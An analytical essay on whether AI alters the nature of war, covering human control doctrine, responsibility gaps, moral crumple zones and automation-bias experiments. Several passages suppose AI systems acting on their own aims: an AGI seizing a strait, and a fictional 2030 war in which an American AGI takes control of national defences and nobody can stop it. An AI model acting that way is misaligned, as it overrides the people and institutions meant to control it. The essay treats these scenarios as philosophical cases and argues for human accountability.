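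He then turns to decisions, where he thinks AI brings more that is new. Strong chess players learned ideas from AlphaZero that nobody had found in centuries of play, and a general might learn from AI in the same way. In a 2005 chess tournament, two amateurs using computers beat grandmasters who also used them, which he takes as evidence that skill in working with the machine matters. He also argues that AI cannot compute dissent or the will to resist, which he considers the most important factors in war. A program might well estimate how long a population will hold out, but making that estimate is not the same as having a will.

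Compagnoni concludes that AI does not change the nature of war "as long as humans remain in control" and can reject what the machine proposes. If that condition fails, he thinks one or two parts of the trinity could collapse, and that passion, unexpectedly, might survive, because a conscious AGI might value itself so highly that it saw any human activity as hostile and lived in permanent fear. This is speculative, since researchers disagree about whether anyone can build such a system, and Compagnoni himself says that its motives are unclear.

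Writing in PLA Daily in January 2025, Rong and Hu ask whether "unmanned" war is still war, and whether force still belongs in its definition. Both work at China's National Defense University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They conclude that the form of war may change but its essence remains. They say war will still compel an enemy to submit and cause wide damage, and that its core is human nature, which culture, history, behaviour and values determine.

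The editor's note above the article names two constants of war, its violence and its coercive purpose. Rong and Hu defend only the coercive purpose, "regardless of whether warfare is 'bloody'". By that looser standard, a trade embargo that ruined a country might count as war.

Their article also resembles Alloui-Cros's in several places. Both discuss the historian Geoffrey Blainey's theory that wars start from miscalculation. Both argue that people cannot outsource ethics, politics and decisions to AI, and that AI will never be free of bias because people make it. The available English text is an AI-assisted translation, so comparing the wording closely is risky, but the Chinese authors may well have drawn on the earlier article. If so, their article is not independent evidence that Chinese and Western thinkers agree.

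de Roucy-Rochegonde, who heads the technology centre at Ifri, a French research institute, argues for a change of nature without relying on AGI. She sets out the case for continuity: the front in Ukraine looks like 1916, with drones doing the work of the machine gun. But war is an act of human will, she argues, so if AI changes the people who wage war, it changes war. Her evidence includes studies suggesting that people lose skills they hand to machines; regular users of satellite navigation, for example, rely less on the part of the brain that stores spatial memory.

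Reading maps is very different from deciding whom to kill. Her argument would also apply to mass schooling and military drill, which changed the people who fought too. By her standard, the nature of war has already changed several times, yet she suggests that AI may be bringing about the first such change in history.

### Machines fighting only machines

On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had captured an enemy position using only robots and drones. Only the attackers are known to have kept their soldiers away, so this falls short of a battle between machines. France plans a robotic combat unit of about 15 ground robots and 60 drones for 2027, and two such units could one day fight each other.

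If the republic and its neighbour fought for the strait with uncrewed boats, the republic might lose all its boats without anyone being hurt. The neighbour's boats could then attack crewed tankers, and the republic, unable to stop them, would give in to protect the crews. The battle could settle the dispute because it would leave the neighbour able to threaten people. If both governments had somehow guaranteed that no person would ever be harmed, the republic would have lost only some expensive boats and would have little reason to give up the strait.

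de Roucy-Rochegonde objects that Clausewitz's duel needs two wills that perceive and test each other, and that courage, honour and fear would vanish from such a battlefield. That is true of the fighting itself. But the two cabinets would still be testing how much the other would risk, and people in the ports would have plenty to fear.

### A war settled by simulation

Blainey's theory suggests how AI might replace fighting. Suppose the strait is worth 100 to each side, each would lose 10 by fighting, and a simulation that both trust gives the republic a 30 per cent chance of winning. War is then worth 20 to the republic (30 − 10) and 60 to the neighbour (70 − 10). Any deal that gives the republic between 20 and 40, and the neighbour the rest, leaves both better off than a war. But if the republic's own software estimates its chance of winning at 60 per cent, the republic will demand at least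 50. The neighbour, still relying on the 30 per cent estimate, will offer no more than 40, and they will fight.

A shared simulation could therefore prevent some wars, but it would be hard to build. Each side would have to reveal where its launchers are and how many deaths it would accept. Each would gain by exaggerating its strength, and the other side could attack any launcher it revealed. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* adds that some wars have causes other than miscalculation, and that precise predictions may make leaders overconfident. The simulation's loser would also have to believe that it would lose a real war. Clausewitz compared fighting to cash payment in a business that runs on credit, because the credit depends on payment even if payment rarely happens.

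If the two governments accept the result and nobody dies, they have reached a settlement, so AI has prevented a war but has not changed the nature of war.

Alloui-Cros retells a stranger case from a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, in which two planets fight by computer and then kill the citizens whom the computer counts as dead. They have done this for 500 years, because a war that leaves their cities intact gives them no reason to stop. Compagnoni imagines something similar, in which two AGI commanders agree on the likely outcome of a battle and each destroys its own forces to match. The killing in *Star Trek* is real, but nobody seems to expect to gain anything by it, so it comes closer than the clash of boats to organised killing without a political purpose.

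### An AI with aims of its own

Compagnoni argues that if an AI turns violent without a purpose it has freely chosen, the result is an unnatural disaster, not a war. If a fault caused a swarm to attack the wrong town, for example, the event would be more like a dam bursting than an enemy attack.

Suppose instead that an AI with its own aims seized the strait to protect undersea cables it needed, and the republic fought back. The conflict would involve two opposed wills, violence and uncertainty. The AI's aim would also be political in a broad sense, because the dispute would be over who controls a shared waterway. Compagnoni doubts that people and AGIs would be at war with each other, because they might not understand each other's aims, just as people do not wage war on cats. But unlike cats, the republic could organise resistance, even against an enemy it did not understand. Its officers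 could decide how to stop the AI without settling whether it was conscious.

This case weakens the doctrine's second premise, that only people have political purposes, more than its first, because war would still be political. Defenders of human leadership would then have to explain why human purposes should prevail.

Zweibelson opens with a fictional war in 2030 between two AGIs. The American system takes control of the country's defences, its Chinese counterpart treats this as a threat, and within hours they have destroyed each other along with nearly all advanced technology. Neither country is sure who won. People had built both systems for national purposes, so politics helped start the war, but nobody could steer or stop it. Zweibelson later asks why an AGI would limit itself to the ideas of Clausewitz, a nineteenth-century Prussian. It might not, but if it wanted something another AGI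 was determined to keep, it would still face an opposing will.

AI might also shape human aims without fighting. Rong and Hu cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who says that computers would not need killer robots because they could get people to pull the trigger. If software persuaded a cabinet to go to war, the cabinet would still sign the order, so under the usual definitions the nature of war would not have changed.

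| Case | Nature as a fixed list | Nature as a mixture | War as something people do in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fight machines, and people are exposed if their side loses | Still war; only its character changes | Changed, if passion and danger shrink far enough | Changed for the fighters, though people still choose the aims |
| Both sides accept a simulated result and nobody dies | Not war | Not war | Not war |
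| A simulation decides whom each side kills | Not war once the political purpose has gone | Changed: reason and chance have almost disappeared | Changed: people die but nobody fights |
| An AI pursues its own aims and people resist | Still war, if an AI's aims can be political | Changed: machine reasoning is a new element | Changed: people are on one side only |

### When a definition settles the answer

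The strategist Colin Gray most plainly stated the view that war's nature is fixed. If that nature is transformed, then "war ceases to be war", as Modern Diplomacy's *How Emerging Technologies Are Redefining the Future of Warfare* (2025) quotes him. This claim cannot be refuted if it is taken as a definition. Hoffman asks whether such a standard is too high. The Strategy Bridge's *The Objective Value of Clausewitz* criticizes a "semantic slugfest" in which people keep redefining violence and politics, even though more than a definition is at stake.

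War on the Rocks' *Ain’t No Party Like a Clausewitz Party* argues that a stable concept of war is essential for practical reasons. If a battle between uncrewed boats did not count as war, for example, a government might start one without consulting its parliament, even though sailors could easily end up dying.

The better reply is to turn the definition into a prediction that when organised groups fight on a large scale, the fighting will continue to serve somebody's political purpose and to surprise the people in charge. It would count against this prediction if fighting went on long after both governments had ordered it to stop, or if both sides' machines forecast every result of a war correctly. De Roucy-Rochegonde recalls that people once expected machine guns to make attacks impossible, aircraft to win wars without ground troops and atomic bombs to make war obsolete. None of this happened.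 That record supports the prediction, but only for weapons that had no aims of their own.

### From what war is to what people must do

Even if war remains a political act, that does not determine whether people or machines should aim the weapons. The fully automated attack that Lacey recommends in Small Wars Journal would still be political.

Some arguments for human control are circular. Alloui-Cros and Hoffman hold that war's nature stays the same as long as people remain in charge, while the doctrine is that people must remain in charge because war's nature stays the same. Either claim may be defensible, but using the first to support the second assumes the conclusion.

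*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* also concludes that AI must remain under human control, but for a different reason. Rong and Hu argue that people may misuse AI in moments of passion. Their English translator finds this logic strange, and it is, because the people who would control the AI are the ones who might act in passion. The argument works better if control means control through institutions, because a rule that two ministers must agree before an attack restrains an angry commander as well as a faulty program.

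The strongest reply to the objection is that a government fights to achieve something, so it already has reason to keep the fighting useful for that end. Clausewitz thought that policy should influence the whole course of a war, as far as the violence allows, because aims change as a war goes on. A weapon that cannot respond to such a change serves the government poorly, even if it is accurate.

This reply also suggests that control is enough if permission to attack lasts no longer than leaders' confidence in the attack's purpose. Leaders will stay confident for the few seconds it takes to stop a missile, but perhaps not while a patrol hunts launchers all night, so only the patrol needs a recall signal or a permission that expires. Leaders must therefore keep the decisions to start a war, set its aims and call off attacks, but they do not need to have someone approve every shot.

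This reasoning is prudential, however. A government that ignored it would fight badly but would not necessarily be doing wrong. Calling a fully automated attack wrong requires a moral premise. De Roucy-Rochegonde argues that soldiers may kill because they share the risk of being killed, whereas a robot shares no risk. But a missile crew hundreds of kilometres from its target hardly shares that risk either. An objection specific to machines needs a further premise, such as that a person must be answerable for each death.

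## Treating weapons as persons and people as weapons

If someone must be answerable for each death, an armed force can make two opposite mistakes. It can treat a weapon as a person, by speaking of it or relying on it as if it had intentions, judgement or responsibility, which makes the people who launched it seem less involved in the result. It can also treat a person as a weapon, by using someone's tasks, body or mind as a part in a larger system. Supporters of human dominance expect it to prevent both mistakes.

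### The warning in Chinese sources

No Chinese military text is known to pair the two dangers, the "humanisation of weapons" (武器的人化) and the "weaponisation of humans" (人的武器化), in these or similar words. The parallel phrasing sounds like a Chinese slogan, but quoting it as Chinese doctrine would be a mistake. Chinese officials do warn against something like the first danger, while Chinese military writers describe something close to the second and mostly look forward to it.

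The official warning came on 11 March 2026, after reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, said that "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" would erode ethical restraint and accountability in war, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. He mentioned the film *The Terminator* and called for "human primacy". The heading of the Chinese version uses 由人主导, "led by people", so "human primacy" is another translation of the familiar doctrine of human dominance. Jiang was criticising Washington, so his words are better evidence of what Beijing wants to be seen opposing than of any limit on its own forces. He did not mention people becoming parts of weapons.

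Liu's article on the three stages of unmanned warfare describes people and weapons in ways that could lead to both dangers. Liu expects people and weapons, as they draw closer cognitively, to become "organic symbionts" that combine human creativity with a machine's speed, precision and resistance to fatigue. The metaphor suggests two partners, although only the person could be tried by a court martial. In Liu's account, weapons also come to resemble living things. A single combat system is like a living body, and a group of them is like an ecosystem whose members compete, survive and repair themselves. The most advanced might become "individuals with independent cognitive capabilities". Liu worries about losing control of these advanced weapons but presents the symbiosis as progress.

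Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng went further in PLA Daily on 24 November 2026, writing that the thinker in war is changing from an individual brain into a "human-machine fusion". They list front-line soldiers, drones, reconnaissance platforms and command centres together as "cognitive nodes", which treats the drone as a thinker and the soldier as one node among many. They say these nodes observe, consider threats, judge the situation and feed their conclusions into the system, and that the remaining nodes can keep this cycle going if the enemy destroys a headquarters.

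Zhang and Meng do divide the work between the human brain, which judges quality, and the machine, which handles quantity. This leaves commanders free for strategy, creative thinking and weighing values. But the article does not discuss who would answer for a decision the fusion reached. The 2025 article that Lim cites, from the same newspaper, states that only a human commander can bear war's risks and responsibility. If the PLA had to investigate a wrongful strike by such a fusion, it would have to separate the human's part from the machine's and ask what the human knew and could have changed.

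### How blame moves to a machine

Suppose that one of the republic's drones hits a lorry and kills the driver and two porters. An army spokesman says that the system decided the lorry was a launcher. This is accurate as shorthand, because the software scored the lorry above a threshold. But an engineer chose the threshold, a contractor assembled the training pictures, an officer chose where and when the drone would patrol, and the cabinet accepted the risk. Saying that the system "decided" attributes an intention to the machine and shifts the blame to it from these people. Engineers can repair or scrap a drone, but nobody can punish it, so nobody is held responsible.

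Filler describes the same process inside a command in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a Pentagon institute for Asia-Pacific security studies. Filler imagines leaders whose software predicts an imminent attack with high confidence. They may feel that the technology compelled them to strike first, although their authority to refuse has not changed. Filler calls the algorithm in this case a "synthetic scapegoat", and uses "moral car wash" for the way confidence scores and procedural checks let leaders experience violence as "technically authorized rather than personally owned".

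In 2019 the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons, one of which is that states drafting policy on these technologies should not anthropomorphise them. Another is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because they cannot transfer accountability to machines. The principles are not binding, and the one on anthropomorphising covers only how states draft policy, not how soldiers talk about weapons or how engineers design them. It is still useful to people drafting treaties. If they required an autonomous weapon to distinguish civilians from soldiers, they would place a legal duty on an object, and they would do better to place it on whoever deploys the weapon.

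The habit is hard to break because it is much older than AI. *Is there a Human in the Machine?* (Johnson, 2024) starts from the philosopher David Hume's observation that people imagine all beings to be like themselves and see faces in the moon. Soldiers do this with robots too. *Bots on the Ground* (Washington Post, 2007) describes a test of a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time. The colonel in charge called the test inhumane and stopped it while the robot was dragging itself forward on its last leg.

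Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal specialists for *Culture and Human-Robot Interaction in Militarized Spaces* (2016). Some had named their robots, and some felt anger or sadness when a blast destroyed one, though they knew it was a tool and said their feelings did not affect their decisions. The robots were remote-controlled, so it was clear who was deciding. These accounts show that soldiers can grow fond of a machine, which might make them slow to send it into danger, but not that they would blame one.

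A laboratory experiment addresses blame more directly. Kahn and colleagues, in *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), had 40 students do a scavenger hunt with a talking robot as referee. The robot miscounted, and the students lost a $20 prize they had won. Afterwards 65 per cent held the robot at least partly accountable. On average they blamed it less than they would have blamed a person but more than a vending machine. The experimenters had staged the mistake, and losing $20 is far less serious than losing a relative, but the students still placed some blame on a machine that had no control over its own programming.

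Designers can strengthen this tendency through a machine's shape and manner. OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into ‘intelligent warfare’* reports that PLA Daily has published a commentary on the combat advantages of humanoid robots, which might combine "tactical flexibility and strategic deterrence". Specialists gave names to tracked robots, so they will probably name robots with arms and a head too. In MIT Media Lab's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?*, the technologist Pat Pataranutaporn worries more about AI that seems friendly and subtly steers its users than about the Terminator type, whose evil intent is obvious. An officer is more likely to question a list of scores than the advice of an assistant that is always polite and usually right.

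### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm that a learning machine causes and for which no person can fairly answer. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considered who could be to blame:

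- The programmers may have warned buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would learn.
- The commander sent it into battle but did not control its choice of target.
- The machine made the choice but cannot suffer, so no punishment of it would count as one.

Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon, and concluded that using one is wrong.

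Sparrow's case depends on an aircraft that has reasons of its own, whereas the drone that hit the lorry had only a score and a threshold. Saying that a commander cannot be blamed because the machine made a free choice assumes that the machine is something like a person, which the UN principle tells states not to assume. Sparrow assumed it because he was writing about future weapons whose choices really would come between the commander and the result. For present weapons, the argument has to rest on unpredictability alone, which makes it easier to answer.

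Filler answers it by appealing to command responsibility. He holds that any gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. A rifle does not need an intention of its own, because the intention belongs to whoever uses it. The law requires commanders to foresee a weapon's effects reasonably well, so they may not use a system in a place where they cannot understand how it will behave, and they are at fault if they do. He compares the commander to a navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship negligently collides with another. The navy still relieves her of command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her.

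Filler also separates traceability, which means that investigators can reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which means that a person must answer for the consequences. A good log can help with accountability, since a drone may record the options its software evaluated and rejected more fully than a frightened soldier could remember his own. But even a perfect record of the strike on the lorry would not settle whom the republic should punish.

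How well this reply works depends on what went wrong. If tests had shown that the software often mistakes refrigerated lorries for launchers, the fault lies with the officer who sent it to a fishing town, or with the superior who kept the results from her. If nobody had tested it on lorries, the testers and the officials who approved the weapon are at fault. The difficult case is a failure that careful people could not have foreseen. Filler's navy might still remove the officer to keep other officers careful, but she would be bearing the consequences without deserving the blame, and Sparrow wanted someone who deserves it. Such a rule can justify ending a career but not sending someone to prison. Ordinary weapons raise the same problem, because a shell with a hidden flaw can also kill a porter without anyone being to blame.

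Criminal law also has a gap. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are responsible for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Human Rights Watch pointed out in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that this rule requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. A prosecutor would have to charge the officer with an unlawful attack of her own and prove what was in her mind when she launched the drones, which is harder than proving she was careless. Treating the drone as her subordinate would make the prosecutor's job easier, but it would mean treating a weapon as a person. Governments can close part of the gap by paying the porters' families whether or not anyone was at fault.

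Responsibility also covers the decision not to use a machine. Filler argues that a commander who rejects a more precise AI system for a familiar but less discriminating method is still responsible for the harm that method causes. If artillery would have killed 20 people at the market, she would have to answer for choosing it.

### Operators and enhanced soldiers

People can become parts of a weapon without any change to their bodies. An officer who approves 60 targets an hour contributes little more than a signature. Filler describes the fear that commanders will become bottlenecks whose main remaining function is to carry liability. He also cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who holds that moral judgement is a skill people keep by practising, so an officer who follows prompts for years may be unable to overrule one when it matters. Experiments on over-trust show that people readily accept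 a machine's answer, but even an operator who distrusts the machine may become part of the weapon because she has no time to act on her doubts.

A brain interface can use even less of a person. In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, described a threat-detection kit made of a camera, software and a cap that records electrical activity in the wearer's brain. The software flagged possible threats and showed the pictures to the wearer in quick succession. When a picture contains something that matters, the brain responds within a fraction of a second, often before the person has consciously identified it. In tests, the software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour, and adding a person in a cap cut these to five. That would make soldiers safer and might prevent some mistaken attacks on lorries. But the system uses the wearer as a filter, relying on her brain's first reaction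 without waiting for her to think about what she has seen.

Enhancement changes the person more lastingly. In 2021 the British and German defence ministries published *Human Augmentation*, which recommends thinking of the person as a platform, the military's usual word for a ship or aircraft that carries weapons. Filler worries about changes that permanently alter the capacities on which judgement depends, not about enhancement as such, since soldiers have long trained their bodies for war and taken stimulants to stay awake. A drug or implant that suppressed fear, hesitation and remorse might produce a calmer soldier who kept every rule of engagement but might no longer notice when obeying the rules had become monstrous. Al-Rodhan, in *AI, war, and transdisciplinary philosophy*, predicts that states will use AI and enhancement to "hack" soldiers' egos and emotions, and that this will make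 war more brutal. Some interventions could have the opposite effect, since rage and panic also lead soldiers to kill civilians.

Consent to taking performance-enhancing drugs is already a problem in the military. In April 2002 an American pilot in Afghanistan bombed Canadian soldiers during a night training exercise, killing four. His lawyers pointed to the amphetamines the air force issued to keep pilots awake. Taking them was officially voluntary, but a commander could judge a pilot who refused unfit to fly a mission. The air force's investigators did not blame the pills, and a general later found the pilot guilty of dereliction of duty. Whatever part the pills played, the air force held him alone accountable for his judgement after giving him a choice he could hardly refuse.

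In a December 2020 opinion, France's Defence Ethics Committee allowed research on augmented soldiers but ruled out changes that would weaken their control over the use of force or their sense of humanity. This is the right limit if the purpose is accountability, because it protects the faculties that make someone answerable for their actions. It would be hard to enforce, since a drug that steadies a soldier's hands may also make her less likely to doubt what she is doing.

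### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different way of using people in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, and so protect the reputation of the technology and its designers.

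One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The confused pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Many accounts blamed the pilots, who did make serious mistakes. Elish adds that automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, then suddenly returned control to them in difficult conditions.

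The 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Its sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the carmaker's own emergency braking. The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, so she is not a pure example of Elish's idea. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a machine that rarely required intervention, a dull job that people are known to do badly.

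The republic's officer could end up in the same position. Her 60 approvals an hour are recorded with her name and the time of each, but the decision to set that pace may appear only in the minutes of a meeting. Filler expects senior leaders to benefit from this, because claiming that they lacked knowledge or control shifts accountability to operators and reduces their own. The officer may also blame herself for killing the porters, even if an inquiry clears her. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) uses the phrase "moral enmeshment" for the position of people in human-machine teams, though some people expect autonomous weapons to shield service members from the moral burden of killing.

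A spokesman who says that the system decided is using the machine as a scapegoat, though it cannot answer for what happened. If he says instead that the operator failed to intervene, the operator becomes the crumple zone, blamed for not doing something that may have been impossible. Both explanations shift blame away from whoever bought the system and set its pace.

### People as data

The people targeted can also become parts of the process, because an autonomous weapon that attacks people must turn them into something its software can match, such as a shape, a heat pattern, a phone or a history of movements. The magazine +972 reported in *Lavender* (2024) that the Israeli system of that name scored nearly every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify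 militants and said that its databases only help analysts cross-check intelligence.

Critics call targeting people by algorithmic score digital dehumanisation. Artillery officers who fire at map coordinates don't think about individuals either, but the scores raise a more specific problem. Uniformed soldiers are targets because of a status that they display and can give up by surrendering. A person's score comes from patterns he may not know about, such as a change of phone or membership of a messaging group. Surrendering doesn't remove the score, and he may never have been a fighter. Human review protects him only if the reviewer considers evidence other than the score.

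Filler extends the point to campaigns that target civilians' beliefs. Planners who judge such a campaign by engagement figures and sentiment scores will miss the loss of trust it causes in a society, because those figures do not measure it.

### Whether keeping people in charge prevents both

Human dominance addresses the danger of treating weapons as persons fairly well. If an officer must lead every team of people and machines, investigators always have someone to ask why the drones were searching a fishing town. But giving her control is harder than naming her, because control requires time, information and the power to refuse. An armed force that names an officer without giving her control no longer blames its machines, but it uses her to absorb the blame for actions she could not control.

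Speed makes this worse, because in both the United States and China, keeping people in charge has become a reason to join them more closely to their weapons. Zweibelson attributes operators' drift out of the loop to biological limits, and one response is to push back those limits. In 2018, DARPA started a programme to build brain interfaces that need no surgery and can both read signals from the brain and send signals to it. In its 2019 announcement, *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces*, the agency listed controlling drones as one possible use. It expected some conflicts to move too fast for people with current technology, and thought an interface could help commanders to "remain meaningfully involved in dynamic operations that unfold at rapid speed". Some Chinese military scientists likewise expect officers to command through links between brain and machine.

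The benefit of a faster interface would probably be small. Suppose an officer spends ten minutes deciding whether a truck is a launcher and then half a second pressing a key. An interface that removed that half-second would make her less than 0.1 per cent faster. For a ship's crew with five seconds to stop a missile, half a second is a tenth of the available time, which could matter, but authority given in advance already works well for that task. In harder cases, thinking takes up most of the time, and a faster connection does not shorten it.

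The interface could save minutes only by replacing some of the officer's thinking. It could act on her first reaction, as the DARPA cap did, or it could send the software's conclusion into her brain so that the truck looked like a launcher to her. In the second case, she would be in the loop only physically, and her approval would no longer check the software because her judgment would come from it. A court trying her could not easily tell whether the intention to kill had been hers, so the responsibility gap would reopen even though a human had approved the attack.

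People can also stay in charge without implants by giving authority in advance, such as permission for a six-hour patrol. Filler favours this approach. As people become less able to react during an attack, he writes, responsibility moves to earlier decisions about the rules of engagement, the limits on the weapon and whether to authorise it. But this puts the commander further from the deaths and makes it easier for her to say that the system decided.

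A rule could reduce that temptation by holding no one responsible for a strike they lacked the time, information or authority to stop, and passing responsibility up to whoever had put them in that position. The general who demanded 60 approvals an hour would then answer for the lorry, which would give him a reason to ask for fewer approvals or more officers. Military law can already punish superiors for their orders and for neglect, but investigators who start with the log of approvals will find the operator first. The rule would also work only if someone at the top had chosen the pace. If the general had accepted the figure his planning software proposed, he would be in the same position as the officer, except that he held a higher rank and had more time to ask questions.

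## Whether the person in charge really decides

A person has real influence over a strike if she can stop it and if her reasons for stopping it don't all come from the software that recommended it. Rules that require a human in the loop deal with her power to stop the strike. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether she has reasons of her own, because an officer who checked the target leaves the same record as one who only accepted the software's recommendation.

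The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this bias can erode a user's ability to control a system meaningfully, since people may follow the system even when other information contradicts it. They may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because no alarm sounded. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's output when it deserves trust.

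### How approval becomes a formality

Software influences the decision before the officer sees anything. Suppose cameras along the republic's coast record 5,000 vehicles a day and the software shows her the 40 that look most like launchers. She can reject any of the 40, but she never sees a launcher that scored too low. Annett and Giordano call such systems "epistemic actors" because they determine which data count as valuable and which options reach a commander. The term makes the software sound like a person, but an officer who chooses from the list has already accepted the software's selection.

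The order of the list also matters, because a hurried officer will spend longest on the first few entries. The pace matters too if the next proposal arrives before she has finished with the previous one.

Operators can also come to approve a machine's actions out of habit. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, often halted with an obscure error message, and the operator pressed P to proceed. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) reports that operators did this dozens or even hundreds of times a day, nearly always without harm. When a real fault occurred, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

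Reliable software can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This behaviour is partly reasonable, because an officer who has checked 200 proposals and found nothing wrong has good grounds to expect the next one to be right, and checking it takes time she could spend on something else.

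### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot, an American air defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In the system's semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and its software is more likely to confuse one object with another.

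Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls that crews were at first told not to use the automatic mode. The army came to rely on it after firing at Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. He warned against this reliance in a 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, a specialist on the army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before any shot.

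That safeguard was in place when the second shootdown happened. Interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that crews prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no missile, and its seeker picked up a US Navy F-18. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the shot. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

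The officer was in the loop and his order caused the launch, but he had not decided to fire. He either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Controlling a weapon therefore depends on knowing what an order will make it do, as well as having the authority to give that order.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operators "were trained to trust the system's software". That trust was well founded for missiles. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot units fired on two of them by mistake. That is about one sortie in 20,000, but it is also 2 of the system's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. When real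 targets are so rare, a system can identify almost every object correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases in which it fires. An operator who judges it by a quiet month will trust it too much when it fires.

Equipment problems contributed as well as over-trust. The radio equipment that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and weak data links left some batteries almost isolated on the battlefield. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop software, citing the Patriot cases and the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, because in their account its combat system identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected the output. Both explanations may hold, since people under stress are more likely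 to reject a correct answer if the display makes it hard to read. But telling crews to be more sceptical will not help much if the software is at fault.

### Experiments on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used an experiment to measure how often people over-trust a machine, which accidents don't show because nobody investigates the days when nothing went wrong. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

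Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Among those who thought the advice came from an AI, people with some knowledge and experience of AI switched most often, at an estimated 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least and 16 per cent for those with the most. After advice from an AI, participants who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25 per cent of the time.

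Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, however. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, little better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The curve therefore measures reliance on AI, only part of which is bias.

The newer study by Kahn and colleagues separates the two. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed the easier rounds, in which people could find the right answer by looking carefully at the aircraft. Cadets gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. In the rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for age, sex,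 practice scores and views of AI.

The cadets also took more account of how much the aid had been tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

Military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the civilians, by which time ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar. They were not yet officers, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so researchers must still largely infer how serving officers and intelligence analysts behave.

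Both groups in the study were counted as rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure may overstate their distrust. The measure treats every unchanged answer as a rejection, and the number of rounds matches the total for all easy rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to include people who had chosen the right answer from the start and had nothing to change.

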